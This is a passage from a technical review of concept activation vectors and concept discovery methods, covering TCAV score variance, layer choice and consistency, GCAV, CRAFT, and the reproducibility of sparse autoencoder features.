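where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s = 0.1$ and $V = 1$, the chance is 69% with 25 random images, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400, so the image's vote settles down. If $s = 0$, it is 50% for every $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau call such images borderline points. All images in a run share one CAV, so borderline votes can flip together instead of averaging out. If a fifth of the zebra photographs do this, the score jumps by 0.2 between runs, however many random images each run uses.

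Few images will have a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the variance would probably keep falling if $N$ became large enough. The variance that remains at realistic values of $N$ differs greatly between cases. For ResNet-50, the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 with the mean difference, and 0.06 to 0.07 with the SVM's loss. For a small network that predicts income from census data, with "male" and "female" as the concepts, the standard deviation with the SVM's loss is about 0.22, which is enough to take a score from 0.7 to just below 0.5.

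To reduce the variance of the score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging it over several runs, each of which needs only a modest number of random images. Doubling the number of runs halves the variance of the average and takes about 1.5 times as long in Captum. When the vector itself needs to be stable, for example to remove a bias from a network, they instead recommend more random images per run. The same should apply to comparing CAVs themselves.

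### Whether a steadier direction is a more correct one

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, compared the two fitting rules on networks that label faces as blond or not blond. Their concept was "necktie", with 200 example images, and the negative examples were faces without a necktie. They fitted 30 CAVs per layer. These are the average scores and standard deviations for the "not blond" class, at the last layer before each network pools its activations:

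| Network | Layer | Mean difference | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | layer4.2 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.967 ± 0.183 |
| DenseNet-121 | denselayer16 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.452 ± 0.340 |
| Inception V3 | Mixed_7c | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.533 ± 0.507 |

With SVMs, ResNet-50 seems to respond to neckties, but the other two networks, whose scores fail the significance test, don't. With the mean difference, all three seem to respond in the same way. The spread for Inception V3 is about as large as it can be, which implies that about 16 of the 30 runs scored 1 and the other 14 scored 0. A single run would therefore have been almost equally likely to give either score.

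The mean difference had the lower average spread in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and dataset that Aslam and colleagues tested. They explain that an SVM's boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, which change with every random sample, while a mean draws on all the examples.

A low spread does not guarantee a correct direction, since a vector that did not depend on the examples would have no spread. Aslam and colleagues give a separate reason to trust the result. About 99.35% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so a network might well learn to treat a necktie as a sign of other hair colours.

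But this imbalance also suggests another explanation for the perfect scores. Blond people are scarce among the necktie images, so the mean difference probably points partly towards "not blond". Moving the activations in that direction would raise the "not blond" logit even if the network ignored neckties. Editing neckties into and out of photographs would help decide between the two explanations.

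The mean difference removes only distractors that are unrelated to the concept label. Suppose that one activation is 1 when an image contains stripes and another is 1 when it contains grass, and that grass appears in 80% of the striped images but 20% of the others. The mean difference is (1, 0.6), which partly points toward grass. A classifier can separate the groups using the first activation alone, so its weights are (1, 0), which is the right direction this time.

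The error can also affect two networks differently. Two networks could have these same activations but different gradients for the "zebra" logit, (1, 0) in the first and (1, −2) in the second. Stripes would raise the logit equally in both, but the sensitivities along the mean difference would be 1 and −0.2, so the TCAV scores would be 1 and 0.

So neither rule is safe in general. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the mean difference gives the worse vector on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. SVM scores agreed better between layers there, and they recommend an SVM for that dataset. Even on the faces, where the mean-difference scores for DenseNet-121 hardly varied between runs, the scores from denselayer16 differed by 0.8 on average from the scores of the pooled layer that follows it.

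### What else the examples show

With both rules, the vector depends on the example images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", in one ResNet18 that recognises scenes. They fitted each concept twice, using photographs from a different public dataset each time. The classifiers worked reasonably well on both datasets, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, which makes them almost perpendicular. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

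They suspect that the results differ because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Part of the gap may also come from the ordinary instability of classifier weights, which one could estimate by fitting two CAVs to separate halves of the same dataset. They advise choosing example images that resemble the network's training data and using only concepts that are easy to learn. They reason that if a network recognises bathrooms more easily than it could recognise bathtubs, it may not be using bathtubs to recognise bathrooms.

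Nicolson and colleagues used synthetic images of small coloured and textured shapes so that they could control what the dataset contained. They trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could have other colours too. In the third, red and triangles always went together. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs showed no positive association in the first version and a slight one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as CAVs for the same concept. The paper calls this association entanglement. Mutually exclusive concepts also often had CAVs pointing in partly opposite directions, so a "red" CAV also represented "not blue" and "not green".

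Entanglement changed the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, as expected, but in the second, "red" did too. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, and they attribute the high score to the CAV. The perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but red could still have raised the logit a little, since every red shape in that version was a triangle.

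The negative examples can change a CAV's meaning as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and fitted CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for, with 70 images per concept. The dataset labels each sign as regular, irregular or absent. When they used random images as negatives, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, barely better than guessing. When they used images in which the sign was absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the most similar CAVs were then often those for opposite concepts. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for instance, had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures", and zero or less with every other concept.

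The likely reason is that both CAVs share the same negatives. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with mean differences. Let $p$ be the change in the activations when vascular structures appear, and $r$ the further shift when they are regular. The "regular" CAV is then $p + r$, and the "irregular" one is $p - r$. If $p$ and $r$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two CAVs is

$$\frac{\|p\|^2 - \|r\|^2}{\|p\|^2 + \|r\|^2}$$

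This is positive whenever the presence of the structures changes the activations more than their regularity does. A user interested in regularity needs irregular structures as negatives, which leaves $2r$.

The problem was hard to see from the TCAV scores. With both kinds of negative examples, irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as doctors would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of CAVs for the medical signs could produce meaningful scores.

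A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images, because a convolutional layer has separate activations for each part of the image. In the melanoma study, the CAV for "dark borders" had most of its weight near the top of the image, which suggests that many of the example images had their border there. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate. But it only slightly evened out the weights for "dark borders", so the network itself may represent borders at the top differently from borders elsewhere.

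Before moving on from this step, a user can check the following:

- Use the same concept images and the same negatives for every network, and publish both with the scores.
- Choose negatives that match the question, such as irregular structures for a question about regularity.
- Look for anything else that differs between the two sets, such as hair colour, background or position, and balance it where possible.
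- Bring the activations to a common scale before fitting a classifier.
- Compute the scores with both a classifier CAV and a mean-difference CAV, and treat a large disagreement as a warning.
- Measure accuracy on images that played no part in the fitting, and check that opposite concepts don't have similar CAVs.
- Average several runs with different random images, report the spread, and repeat the test with different concept images.
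- If it is possible to make pairs of images that differ only in the concept, compare the CAV with the change in activations between them.

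## Choosing the layer

The same example images, fitted with the same rule, give a different CAV at every layer of a network, so the user has to decide which layer to test. The choice can change the score a lot. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) scored "striped" for the class "zebra" at nine layers of GoogLeNet and got an average of 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Rane and colleagues point out that even adjacent layers often give inconsistent scores, and treat this as one sign that CAV scores are unstable.

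Some of the disagreement is noise from fitting the CAVs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends averaging the scores over several random sets to reduce it. But two CAVs can give opposite results even without this noise.

### How two layers can disagree

Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a layer has two activations, the next layer applies a ReLU to each, and the "zebra" logit is the first result minus the second.

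Suppose also that every striped example has activations (−1, 2) in the first layer and every random example has (−5, 0). The mean-difference CAV in that layer points along (4, 2). After the ReLU, the striped examples have activations (0, 2) and the random ones have (0, 0), so the CAV in the second layer points along (0, 2).

Now take zebra photographs in which both activations are positive, such as (3, 1). The gradient of the logit is (1, −1) in both layers. Without rescaling the CAVs to length 1, which wouldn't affect the signs, the sensitivities are:

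$$(4, 2)\cdot(1, -1) = 2 \qquad\qquad (0, 2)\cdot(1, -1) = -2$$

The TCAV score is therefore 1 in the first layer and 0 in the second, for the same concept, class and network. Each score is correct for its own direction. Striped examples have a much higher first activation than random ones, but both values are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the second CAV doesn't capture the difference. In the zebra photographs the first activation is already positive, so raising it raises the logit.

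### Layer consistency

Nicolson and colleagues define what it would take for two CAVs to be equivalent. Let $F$ be the part of the network between an earlier layer and a later one, so that $a_2 = F(a_1)$. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are layer consistent if, for every input,

$$F(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

Moving along the CAV in the earlier layer must have the same effect as moving along the CAV in the later one. The rest of the network would then receive the same activations either way and produce the same logits.

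Very few functions allow this. Rearranging the definition gives

$$v_2 = F(a_1 + v_1) - F(a_1)$$

The left side is one fixed vector, so the right side can't depend on $a_1$. Its derivative with respect to $a_1$ must therefore be zero, which means that $F'(a_1 + v_1) = F'(a_1)$. The derivative of $F$ repeats itself every time the activations move by $v_1$. Integrating a function like that gives

$$F(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

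where $g$ is periodic, with $g(a + v_1) = g(a)$, $M$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant. This is the theorem: layer-consistent vectors exist only if the map between the layers is linear (plus a constant) apart from a part that is periodic in the CAV. The matching vector in the later layer is then $Mv_1$, which must not be zero.

One function with a periodic part is $a + \sin(2\pi a)$, which rises by exactly 1 whenever $a$ rises by 1, wherever $a$ starts. But a half-step from 0 raises it by 0.5, and a half-step from 0.25 lowers it by 1.5. Nicolson and colleagues think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic function whose period happens to match a CAV. TCAV also measures very small steps, and if the two vectors had to match for steps of every size, the map would have to be linear along the CAV.

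A single ReLU is enough to break the condition, because the same step in its input can change its output by different amounts. Adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at 0, adding 1 to −0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and adding 1 to 1 raises it by 1.

The proof lets the activations take any value, but a real layer produces only some values. If the images in use kept every relevant ReLU on the same side of zero, the map would be linear for those images and a consistent vector could exist. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how far real CAVs are from consistency. They moved the activations of ResNet-50 along the "striped" CAVs of two layers, usually by 1% of the activations' average length, and recorded the distance between the two results. The distance was smaller than for CAVs fitted to random images, but it wasn't zero. It stayed above zero even when they searched for the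 best possible vector in the later layer, so a better method of fitting CAVs would not have made them consistent.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, used a different fitting rule, which pairs activations that have the concept with the nearest ones that don't, then finds one vector that points in roughly the same direction as the differences within the pairs. Walker tested it on the class token of a vision transformer that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using the classes as concepts. Between layers 10 and 11, the new vectors were typically more consistent than CAVs. Across the whole network, the error peaked at layers 5 and 6 and was lowest near the end. Walker tentatively suggests that the middle layers separate the finer details of the classes, which the later layers then refine. The error could also be low near the end because those layers change their input less.

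Layer consistency is a stricter condition than TCAV needs, however. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the heads after the two layers, and let $J(a_1)$ be the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla h_1(a_1) \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2(a_2) \cdot J(a_1)\,v_1$$

A score from the earlier layer is thus the same as a score from the later layer with $J(a_1)v_1$ in place of $v_2$. The direction $J(a_1)v_1$ can vary from image to image, while $v_2$ stays fixed. The two scores will agree if both directions usually raise the logit or both usually lower it, even if the directions are very different. So the theorem rules out equivalent CAVs in almost any real network, but it doesn't determine how often the scores will conflict.

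### How often the scores conflict

The clearest conflict comes from Elements, Nicolson and colleagues' dataset of synthetic shapes. They tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". At the layer called layers.3, the score suggested that crosses made the class more likely. At the next layer, layers.4, it suggested the opposite. Low accuracy doesn't explain the conflict, because the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested.

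The later layer's answer is probably right here. Every shape in the "cross" examples is a cross, so moving towards them means moving away from squares, which should lower the logit. With real photographs there is often no such clue. In the same paper's melanoma network, the score for "ruler" was above the null score at layer3.4 and below it at layer4.2. The accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

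Whether a concept appears to have any effect often depends on the layer. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the score at layer4.1 suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while the scores at earlier layers suggested that these classes weren't sensitive to stripes. The "striped" classifiers were more than 96% accurate at all of these layers.

To find out how common disagreement is, the same researchers compute a consistency score for each pair of concept and class. If $p$ is the fraction of layers whose TCAV score is above the null score, the consistency score is

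$$|2(p - 0.5)|$$

This measure is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the null score and 0 when they split evenly. With eight layers, a 7–1 split gives 0.75 and a 6–2 split gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | six-layer convolutional network | ResNet-50 |
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
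| Pairs scoring exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

These figures are much better than chance. If each of eight layers fell above or below the null score at random, the mean would be about 0.27, and 93% of pairs would score 0.5 or less. A single layer therefore usually gives the same sign as most of the others. But a user who tests 20 concepts at one layer should expect a few where a substantial minority of layers would give the opposite sign.

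The consistency score also does not reflect the size of the differences. With a null score of 0.5, TCAV scores of 0.51 and 1.00 count as agreement, while 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreement.

### Why the last layers score only 0 or 1

It may seem natural to avoid the problem by always testing the penultimate layer, which is closest to the prediction. Aslam and colleagues propose this in E-TCAV, a faster version of TCAV, but the penultimate layer has an odd property. The head after it is linear, so the logit for class $k$ is

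$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

The gradient of this function is $w_k$ for all activations, so the conceptual sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v_C$ for every image. If this number is positive, every image counts as positive and the TCAV score is 1. Otherwise, none do and the score is 0. *E-TCAV* states this result as a theorem.

The theorem also applies to some layers before the penultimate one. ResNet-50 averages each channel over the image before its final linear map, and averaging is linear too, so the last convolutional block, layer4.2, can also score only 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues had noticed this and left such layers out of their tests on Elements and ImageNet. (They did include layer4.2 in the melanoma test, so unless they changed the standard head, one side of the conflict over rulers came from scores of this kind.)

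Averaging over several CAVs can still give a score between 0 and 1 in these layers, but the score then reflects the share of CAVs that have a positive product with the class weights. This explains the odd average of 0.533 for neckties in Inception V3, which means that about half the CAVs had a positive product, not that neckties affected about half the faces. When the product is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for every image at once. The smooth curve in *α-TCAV* avoids this jump.

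The property does make the calculation quick. Instead of computing a gradient for every image, the software multiplies two vectors once, which reduced the running time by 13% to 32% in Aslam and colleagues' tests. They recommend using the penultimate score as a substitute for the score at any of the last five layers. To justify this, they measure the agreement between a layer $l$ and the penultimate layer $p$ as one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over the concepts:

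$$\text{agreement} = \text{average of } \left(1 - |\text{TCAV}_l - \text{TCAV}_p|\right)$$

They report that agreement is mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one. With mean-difference CAVs, this is true of 38 of the 48 combinations of layer, image network and dataset in that range. The results for ResNet-50 on two of the datasets show how much agreement can vary:

| Layer | Skin lesions, mean difference | Skin lesions, SVM | ImageNet, mean difference | ImageNet, SVM |
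|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| layer4.1 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| layer4.0 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| layer3.5 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| layer3.4 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

On the skin lesions, the substitution works well with the mean difference. On ImageNet it fails by layer3.5, and at layer3.4 agreement is only 0.244 with the mean difference and 0.443 with an SVM. The ImageNet test covered just one concept, stripes, and a few animal classes, so it gives little evidence about other concepts. Agreement is also low on a dataset of synthetic shapes, where an Inception V3 layer four steps before the penultimate one had an agreement of 0.237 with the mean difference.

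Agreement was bound to be high at two of the layers. Averaging the activations before or after pooling gives the same result, so the mean-difference CAV at layer4.2 always gives the same sign as the one at the penultimate layer, as long as both use the same images. The same is true of the last block of Inception V3. These two layers account for eight of the 38 combinations with agreement above 0.75. Without them, the count is 30 of 40.

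If the penultimate score is 1, the agreement for that concept is the earlier layer's own score. An earlier score of 0.75 then gives an agreement of 0.75, even though the response is not positive for a quarter of the images. An earlier score of 0.5, which means no consistent effect, gives an agreement of 0.5 whether the penultimate score is 0 or 1. High agreement shows that the concept's effect at the earlier layer is mostly in the same direction as at the penultimate layer. An agreement of 0.244 shows that it is usually in the opposite direction, so using the penultimate score in place of the layer3.4 score would often give the wrong answer about stripes at that layer.

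Even where agreement is high, the substitution discards differences needed to compare networks. If stripes scored 0.9 at an earlier layer in one network and 0.6 in another, both scores could become 1. Conversely, two networks with almost identical sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 would score 1 and 0.

### Combining the layers into one vector

He and colleagues try to remove the choice of layer altogether. Their method, the Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), combines the CAVs from all the chosen layers into a single vector. They train it in three stages:

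1. Each layer gets its own autoencoder, a pair of small networks that compress a vector and then restore it. The autoencoders convert CAVs of different lengths into codes of the same length, 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet. Training rewards them for restoring a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the original CAV.
2. Another small network adjusts the codes. Training pulls together the codes for the same concept from different layers and pushes them away from the codes of CAVs fitted to random images. A second term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, penalises changing the codes too much.
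3. A third network weighs the adjusted codes against each other and averages them into one code, the GCAV. The autoencoder for each layer then converts this code back into a direction in that layer.

The last step gives every layer a new CAV, which He and colleagues use to compute TCAV scores in the usual way. For "dotted" and "zebra", the standard deviation of the score across GoogLeNet's layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. Scores for other textures and two other networks also varied less across layers, though the size of the reduction differed between architectures.

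There is an obvious objection to this result. In the third stage, the loss is a weighted sum of two terms, and one of them is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{var}} \cdot \text{variance of the scores} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} \cdot \text{change in the vectors}$$

The method is trained to reduce the number that the paper reports as its main success, so a fall in that number isn't evidence that the layers have more in common than TCAV suggested. He and colleagues' own tests with parts of the method removed make it possible to check how much the loss contributes. These are the standard deviations across GoogLeNet's layers for "zebra":

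| Concept | Ordinary TCAV | GCAV without stage 3 | GCAV without stage 2 | Full GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dotted | 0.218 | 0.297 | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| striped | 0.185 | 0.220 | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| zigzagged | 0.232 | 0.281 | 0.139 | 0.027 |

Aligning the codes helped only in combination with the third stage, which penalises variance. Without that stage, the spread was larger than with ordinary TCAV. The weights also matter, and He and colleagues normally give the variance term three times the weight of the other term. With equal weights, the standard deviation for "striped" was 0.172, hardly better than with ordinary TCAV, and with the weights reversed it was 0.192, slightly worse than with ordinary TCAV.

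The objection is therefore mostly right, although training a method to give stable scores is fine if the vectors keep their meaning. The second term in the loss is meant to protect that meaning. When He and colleagues removed it from both stages that use it, the scores for "striped" were about 0.5 at every layer, which is stable but useless. With the term included, "striped" still had the highest average score of the three textures and "dotted" the lowest, as with ordinary TCAV.

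The averages are less reassuring. For "zigzagged", the average went from 0.647 to 0.503, so an apparent positive effect disappeared. For "striped", it was 0.699 with the standard settings, but ranged from 0.510 to 0.841 when He and colleagues changed the weights in the second and third stages. Depending on the settings, a user could conclude that stripes have almost no consistent effect on "zebra" or a strong one. With GCAV, the result seems to depend less on the layer and more on how the user trains GCAV.

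In another test, which measures something the loss doesn't directly penalise, He and colleagues altered the "dotted" images so that their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet resembled those of "striped" images. The ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. A vector that combines nine layers should be harder to distort through one of them, so this is an advantage against tampering, but it doesn't show that the original GCAV score was correct.

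The CAVs that GCAV produces aren't layer consistent either. Each layer still has one fixed vector, so the theorem applies to them as it does to ordinary CAVs. GCAV makes the scores similar across layers, but it doesn't make the effects of moving along the vectors similar.

### Layer differences as information

Kim and colleagues interpret the differences between layers more favourably, as information about where in the network a concept is learned. They measured the accuracy of the concept classifiers at each layer on held-out images. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, but increased in the higher layers for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people. This fits a long line of evidence that early layers detect simple features and later ones combine them. If a layer can't yet separate cars from other things, a "car" score from that layer carries very little information,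 and a different score from a later layer doesn't contradict it.

The TCAV paper interprets scores near the logits as reflecting a more direct influence on the prediction. In GoogLeNet, "striped" influenced "zebra" in earlier layers, while the effect of a race concept on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the end. A method that forced each concept to have the same score at every layer would hide these differences.

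Nicolson and colleagues find some support for this view. They generated images that strongly activate a CAV and compared them across the layers of ResNet-50. For "car", the images from earlier layers showed box-like shapes unrecognisable as cars, while those from later layers showed whole sections of cars. They suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept, and that TCAV therefore runs a slightly different test at each layer.

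This interpretation is most convincing when a concept has no effect in early layers and a clear effect later, or when classifier accuracy rises at the same layer as the score. It is less convincing for a reversal like the one for "cross", where accuracy was high at both layers. The two CAVs may represent different components of a cross, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify those components or to rule out that the classifiers learned something else.

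Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers rather than abandoning them. They regard consistent scores as a reason for more confidence, since each layer provides another test. They reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked for inconsistency between layers, entangled concepts or the effects of position. The few that had checked did so only by fitting CAVs at more than one layer.

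Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because every layer's CAV is trained on the same example images, and a flaw in those images can distort all the CAVs in the same way. The melanoma network's scores for medical signs were often consistent across layers despite the doubts about their CAVs.

### Selecting and reporting layers

The user should choose the layers before seeing any scores. With eight layers available, a user can easily find one that supports the expected answer, and a reader who sees only that layer can't tell that it was chosen for its score. The correction for multiple tests also has to count every layer tested.

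A reasonable starting point is the later part of the network, which contains less irrelevant information and represents more complex concepts. Nicolson and colleagues test layers there and keep those where the classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on new images. Accuracy at each layer is a better guide than depth alone, because some concepts are harder to classify in later layers. In the melanoma network, accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in the later layers, probably because these concepts depend on position in the image.

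Scores from layers with only linear steps after them shouldn't be averaged with scores from other layers, because a score of 1 there means only that one dot product, between the gradient and the CAV, was positive. For such a layer, it is more informative to report the dot product itself and how much it varies between CAVs.

For the remaining layers, the report should list the score, the null score, the spread between runs and the classifier accuracy at each layer. A statement such as "above the null score at seven of eight layers" is more useful than an average, because strong positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average and look like no effect.

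When reliable layers give opposite signs, the user can look for the cause by moving the activations of some class images a small step along the earlier CAV, running the network up to the later layer, and comparing the resulting change with the later CAV. If the resulting change and the later CAV point in very different directions, the two scores measure the effects of different changes, and example images for each CAV may help show what those changes are. A more direct test, where possible, is to edit the concept into real images and record the logit. Otherwise, the CAV test is inconclusive, as Nicolson and colleagues reported for rulers.

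A comparison between networks should cover the same range of layers in each, rather than a single layer chosen by name or position. If "striped" scores vary by 0.3 between the layers of one network, a gap of 0.3 between two networks may reflect only the choice of layers.

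## Finding concepts in a layer without labelled examples

TCAV tests only the concepts that the user thinks of. If a network recognises zebras partly by the grass around them, and nobody collects pictures of grass, TCAV will not reveal this. Concept discovery methods instead search a layer's activations for recurring patterns, and the user then names them.

Discovery methods still depend on the layer, and their list of concepts also comes from the network. Two people who run TCAV on different networks can both test the concept "striped". If they run a discovery method instead, they get two lists, and "striped" may appear on only one.

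### Clusters, factors and single units

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues automated the collection of concept examples in 2019 with Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE). ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments of similar colour and texture, at several sizes. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, records its activations at a chosen layer, and groups segments whose activations lie close together. ACE then removes outliers from each group and uses the remaining segments as concept examples in an ordinary TCAV test, which gives the group a score. The choice of layer affects both the grouping and the scores.

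ACE assigns each segment to a single concept. *CRAFT* allows mixtures. Kondapaneni and colleagues, who use the same extraction method, describe the steps. They take the images that the network assigns to one class, cut them into evenly spaced patches and record the patches' activations at one layer. This gives a matrix $A$ with one row per patch and one column per activation. They then choose a number of concepts, $k$, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

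$$A \approx UW$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $W$ is a concept, represented as a pattern of activations. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one patch contains. To name a concept, the user looks at the patches with the highest coefficients for it.

CRAFT requires non-negative activations, which *Sparks of Explainability* notes is true of any layer that ends in a ReLU. CRAFT also keeps $U$ and $W$ non-negative, so concepts can only add to each other. To estimate each concept's importance, it randomly weakens concepts, rebuilds the activations from $UW$, runs the head on them and measures how much of the variation in the logit is due to each concept. It can also split a concept into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer.

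In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow. The choice of layer affects $A$, the head and $W$, whose rows have one entry per activation. The concepts also depend on the class, because CRAFT factorises each class separately.

Concept Relevance Propagation, also from 2022, treats each unit of a layer, such as a channel, as a concept, without fitting anything. It builds on a method that passes the logit backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the activations that produced it. Schnake and colleagues explain that the concept version follows only the part that flows through one chosen unit. This produces a heatmap for the unit and the unit's share of the logit. The user then names the unit from the images that activate it most.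 However, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Because the concepts are the layer's own units, retraining the network can also change what every one of them means.

### Sparse autoencoders

By 2026, the standard tool for discovering concepts was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It computes a list of coefficients $z$ from the activations $h$, then tries to rebuild the activations from the coefficients:

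$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ makes the coefficients non-negative and most of them zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary vectors, and each one is a candidate concept, usually called a feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error, plus a penalty in some versions:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i$$

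The penalty pushes unneeded coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the useful ones. If a single feature should have a coefficient of 5, minimising $(5 - z)^2 + 2z$ gives 4. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each input.

Unlike in CRAFT, the dictionary usually has more features than the layer has activations, and all classes share one dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used layers of 768 activations and dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features, of which about 32 to 128 were active for each input. The output is the dictionary and the coefficients for every image. A dictionary vector is a direction in the layer, so it can replace a CAV in the conceptual sensitivity formula, and like a CAV it depends on that layer's coordinates.

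### Why "concept 7" has no fixed meaning

Suppose three images have these activations in a layer with three units, and a factorisation finds two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the user names the concepts "stripes" and "grass", the first image contains only stripes, the second only grass and the third some of each. A second run on the same activations could equally well return this:

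$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Stripes are now concept 2 instead of concept 1. Their pattern is twice as large, so their coefficients are half as large. Both versions multiply out to exactly the same activations, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Rescaling every concept to length 1, as SAE training normally does with dictionary vectors, removes the difference in scale. The order remains arbitrary, and 16 concepts can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

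In this example only the scale and order can vary, because the zeros in the concept patterns rule out any other non-negative answer. Real activations may allow the concepts themselves to vary. For example, three images with activations (4, 2), (1, 2) and (3, 3) are exact mixtures of the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), but also of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first image contains one concept from the first pair but both from the second. Two runs that each found one of these pairs would therefore give different concepts for the same images.

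Researchers compare two dictionaries from the same layer by computing the cosine similarity between every vector in one and every vector in the other. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This doesn't work for dictionaries from different networks, because their vectors lie in different activation spaces.

### How far two dictionaries from one layer agree

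SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only in the seed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two SAEs twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% were shared. When they compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

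Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test found that this description predicted its activity well. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the second SAE that had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A user who trained only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no such concept.

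Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a vector with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look much better than 42%, but the test used a different layer and dictionary size, and it was more lenient because it compared only decoder vectors and let several features share one partner.

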